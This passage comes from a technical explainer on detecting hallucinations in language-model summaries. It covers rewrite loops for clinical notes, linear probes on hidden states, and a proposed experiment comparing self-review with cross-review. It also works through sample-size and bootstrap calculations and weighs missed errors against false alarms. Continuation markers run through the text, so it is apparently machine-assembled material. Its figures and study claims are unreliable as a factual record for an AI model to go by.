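Some systems go on to rewrite the passages they mark. Piya and Beheshti (2026), in *AgenticSum*, built one for clinical notes. It shortens the note, writes a draft and checks each sentence in two ways. A language model judges whether the full note supports the sentence, and the system also measures how much of the model's attention went to the note while it wrote:

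attention score = attention to the note / attention to the note and the summary so far

The system rewrites a sentence if it fails the support check or has a low attention score. A low score may mean that the model made something up, but a sentence can also score well when the model has misread the source. For example, the model could write "Thursday" while attending closely to the sentence about Wednesday.

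In a survey, 23 people compared drafts with their corrected versions for three notes. Between 78 and 91 per cent judged the draft to have more hallucinations. The average severity fell from about 3.9 to 2.0 on a scale where 1 means none. This is encouraging, but three notes are very few, and all three drafts contained hallucinations, so the survey can't measure how often the system damages a sound summary.

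Two design choices also seem risky. The rewriting step uses the shortened note, which may lack the evidence needed for a correction. The system also stops when a round produces no new marks, even if old ones remain. Anyone who builds such a loop should keep the first draft, show the remaining marks to a person and count the errors that rewriting introduces.

### Detectors that read a model's internal states

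With an open model, you can look for errors in the numbers it computes as it processes a text. A common detector is a linear probe, which takes the hidden state h of each token and computes

probability of an error = σ(w · h + b)

where training sets w and b, and σ turns any number into a probability. This adds almost no computing time, but someone has to label the training texts.

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect invented names, dates and citations in long answers. Their best version for Llama 3.3 70B found 72 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 10 per cent of the correct ones. The probes were trained to detect false statements about the world, though, so they might not flag a true date that the source doesn't contain.

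*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes earlier work in which probes had a higher span-F1 than expert annotators on summaries. This may be partly because annotators often disagree about where a span begins and ends.

You may not need the weights of the model that wrote the summary, because another model can read the text and supply the hidden states. When Obeso and colleagues did this, AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. In some cases, Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, found that a smaller model's states located the start of a hallucination slightly better than those of the model that wrote the text. Their main comparison had only 57 hallucinations, all in answers to questions, and the result depended on the type of detector. Neither study suggests that a model's hidden states reveal much more about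 its own errors than another model's states do.

The gain from using a model's internals can also be small. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, Itkin (2026) reached an AUROC of 0.82 with text features and scores from small external models. Attention patterns from a separate open model gave 0.84, and combining the two approaches gave 0.87. A prompt is much less work for someone who only wants to check summaries.

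### An experiment that would answer the main questions

Take 200 documents of the kind you want to summarise and have two models, A and B, write one summary of each. Both models then tag all 400 summaries in fresh requests that don't mention who wrote them. They do this in four ways:

- Tags only.
- Reasons, then tags.
- Tags, then reasons.
- Several runs with tags only, combined by a rule chosen in advance, that use as many tokens as one run with reasons.

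If reasons and tags take 1,000 tokens and tags alone take 200, the last condition needs five runs. Without it, you couldn't tell whether any benefit of reasoning came simply from using more tokens.

The definition of an error, the output format and the example in the prompt should stay the same throughout, and any hidden reasoning should be turned off. Testing self-tagging also requires each model to continue its original answer with tags, once after giving reasons and once without them. Both versions must start from the same saved summary. If the software can't continue a saved answer, the closest substitute is a second message in the same conversation.

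| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Does reasoning first help? | Reasons then tags, against tags only |
| Is the benefit due to the reasoning or the extra tokens? | Reasons then tags, against several runs with tags only |
| Does the position of the reasons matter? | Reasons then tags, against tags then reasons |
| Does a separate request help? | The same model on the same summary, in a fresh request and in its original answer |
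| Are models worse at checking their own summaries? | A against B on A's summaries, and B against A on B's |

For the last question, let R(A, B) be the recall of checker A on B's summaries. The effect of self-review is then

½ × [R(A, A) − R(B, A) + R(B, B) − R(A, B)]

In the earlier invented example with models A and B, this comes to −10 points. Averaging the two differences cancels out any general advantage of one checker.

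The people who label the summaries shouldn't know who wrote them or see any tags. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* describes a sensible procedure for its first round of labelling, in which two annotators labelled each sample, two more joined if the first two disagreed, and another two joined if there was still no clear majority.

Annotators will still miss some errors, so it's worth showing them the passages that only the models marked. Those passages should come from every condition, and the annotators shouldn't be told which condition each came from. If people reviewed only the marks made with reasoning, the corrected labels would favour reasoning.

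A model can't yet replace human annotators. In *TPA* (2025), Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with RAGTruth's human labels on 82 per cent of 450 texts, counting only the verdict on each text as a whole. If a model supplied the labels, a difference of a few points between two taggers would be hard to trust with that many disagreements.

You also need a rule for when a model has found an error, for example when it marks at least half of the characters in it. A model that marks everything would pass, so you also need to count the marks on supported sentences.

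### How many errors the test needs

Suppose recall is 50 per cent without reasoning and 65 per cent with it. A test with 80 per cent power has an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. If each condition had its own set of summaries, the number of unsupported spans per group would be

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.15² ≈ 167

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent significance level and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power. If one sentence in twenty contains an unsupported span, each group needs about 3,300 sentences. The 2023 test of nine prompts, which had 11 errors, was far too small.

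Detecting a larger effect would take fewer errors. About 25 per group would be enough for the rise from 22 to 58 per cent that Kadotani and colleagues measured without a source, but the effect is probably smaller with a source.

Pairing also reduces the number. In the experiment above, each model tags the same errors with and without reasoning, so the easy errors that it finds both times and the hard ones that it misses both times don't blur the comparison. Only the errors whose result changes count. If d is the share that changes, the number of errors needed is

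n = (1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − 0.15²))² / 0.15²

| Found only with reasoning | Found only without | Errors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 32.5% | 17.5% | 172 |
| 25% | 10% | 120 |
| 20% | 5% | 85 |

In the top row, whether the model finds an error with reasoning is unrelated to whether it finds it without. Even then, testing both conditions on the same errors requires 172 errors, while using separate groups would require 334. The other rows are more realistic, because an error that is easy to find one way is usually easy to find the other way.

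With six sentences per summary, the 400 summaries have 2,400 sentences and about 120 errors. If two people each spend a minute on every sentence, the labelling takes 80 hours of their combined time. The fresh requests would cost about $45 at the prices above, assuming 1,500 input tokens each.

The same 120 errors, split between the two writers, can also be enough to detect a 15-point effect of self-review. Testing whether reasoning helps more with a model's own summaries than with other summaries takes roughly four times as many errors, because that test compares two differences.

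These calculations treat the errors as independent, which they aren't quite. A confusing article can cause several errors and may lead both models to make mistakes. Counting words makes the problem much worse. In RAGTruth, Itkin found that the word after an unsupported word was also unsupported 90 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent after a supported word. If that pattern held throughout, 1,000 consecutive words would give about as much information on the share of unsupported text as 55 independent ones.

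The margin of error should therefore come from resampling whole documents. To do this, you draw 200 documents at random from your 200, allowing repeats, and keep both summaries and all the tags for each one drawn. You then calculate the difference in recall. After you have done this 2,000 times, the middle 95 per cent of the differences form the interval. If it is much wider than you planned for, the test needs more documents rather than more sentences from the same ones.

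### Weighing missed errors against false alarms

Let M be the cost of a missed error, F the cost of a false alarm and p the chance that a passage is unsupported. Marking the passage pays off if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a false alarm wastes 5 minutes, a missed error in meeting notes wastes 20 minutes, and a missed error in a medical summary does as much harm as losing 10 hours. Then a passage is worth marking if its chance of being unsupported is above 20 per cent in the meeting notes or above 0.8 per cent in the medical summary.

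The same costs can decide between two checkers. In the test by Liu and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol and a decision model called Perplexity Decider had the same balanced accuracy on RAGTruth, 82.7 per cent. But GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9 per cent of the faulty texts and flagged 28.8 per cent of the sound ones, while Perplexity Decider missed 31.5 per cent and flagged 3.2 per cent. For 100 summaries, 10 of them faulty, the expected costs in minutes are:

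| Method | Medical summaries | Meeting notes |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 6,000 | 200 |
| Perplexity Decider | 1,904 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 484 | 141 |
| A person checks every summary | 450 | 450 |

For example, the GPT-6 Sol figure for medical summaries is 0.059 × 10 × 600 + 0.288 × 90 × 5 = 484. The table leaves out the time spent on faulty summaries and assumes that a person who checks one finds the error.

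For meeting notes, the checker with few false alarms is better. For medical summaries, a person should read everything, and the checker's marks can show where to look first. The medical result is close. If people caught only three quarters of the errors, having them check only the summaries that GPT-6 Sol flags would be slightly cheaper, but both methods would then miss far too many errors for a hospital.

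Your own error rates should replace these, especially since some of GPT-6 Sol's false alarms are probably errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed. Which checker is better also depends on the share of summaries that are faulty. If one in ten is faulty, GPT-6 Sol is the better of the two when a missed error is more than 9 times as bad as a false alarm. If one in a hundred is faulty, a missed error has to be more than 99 times as bad.
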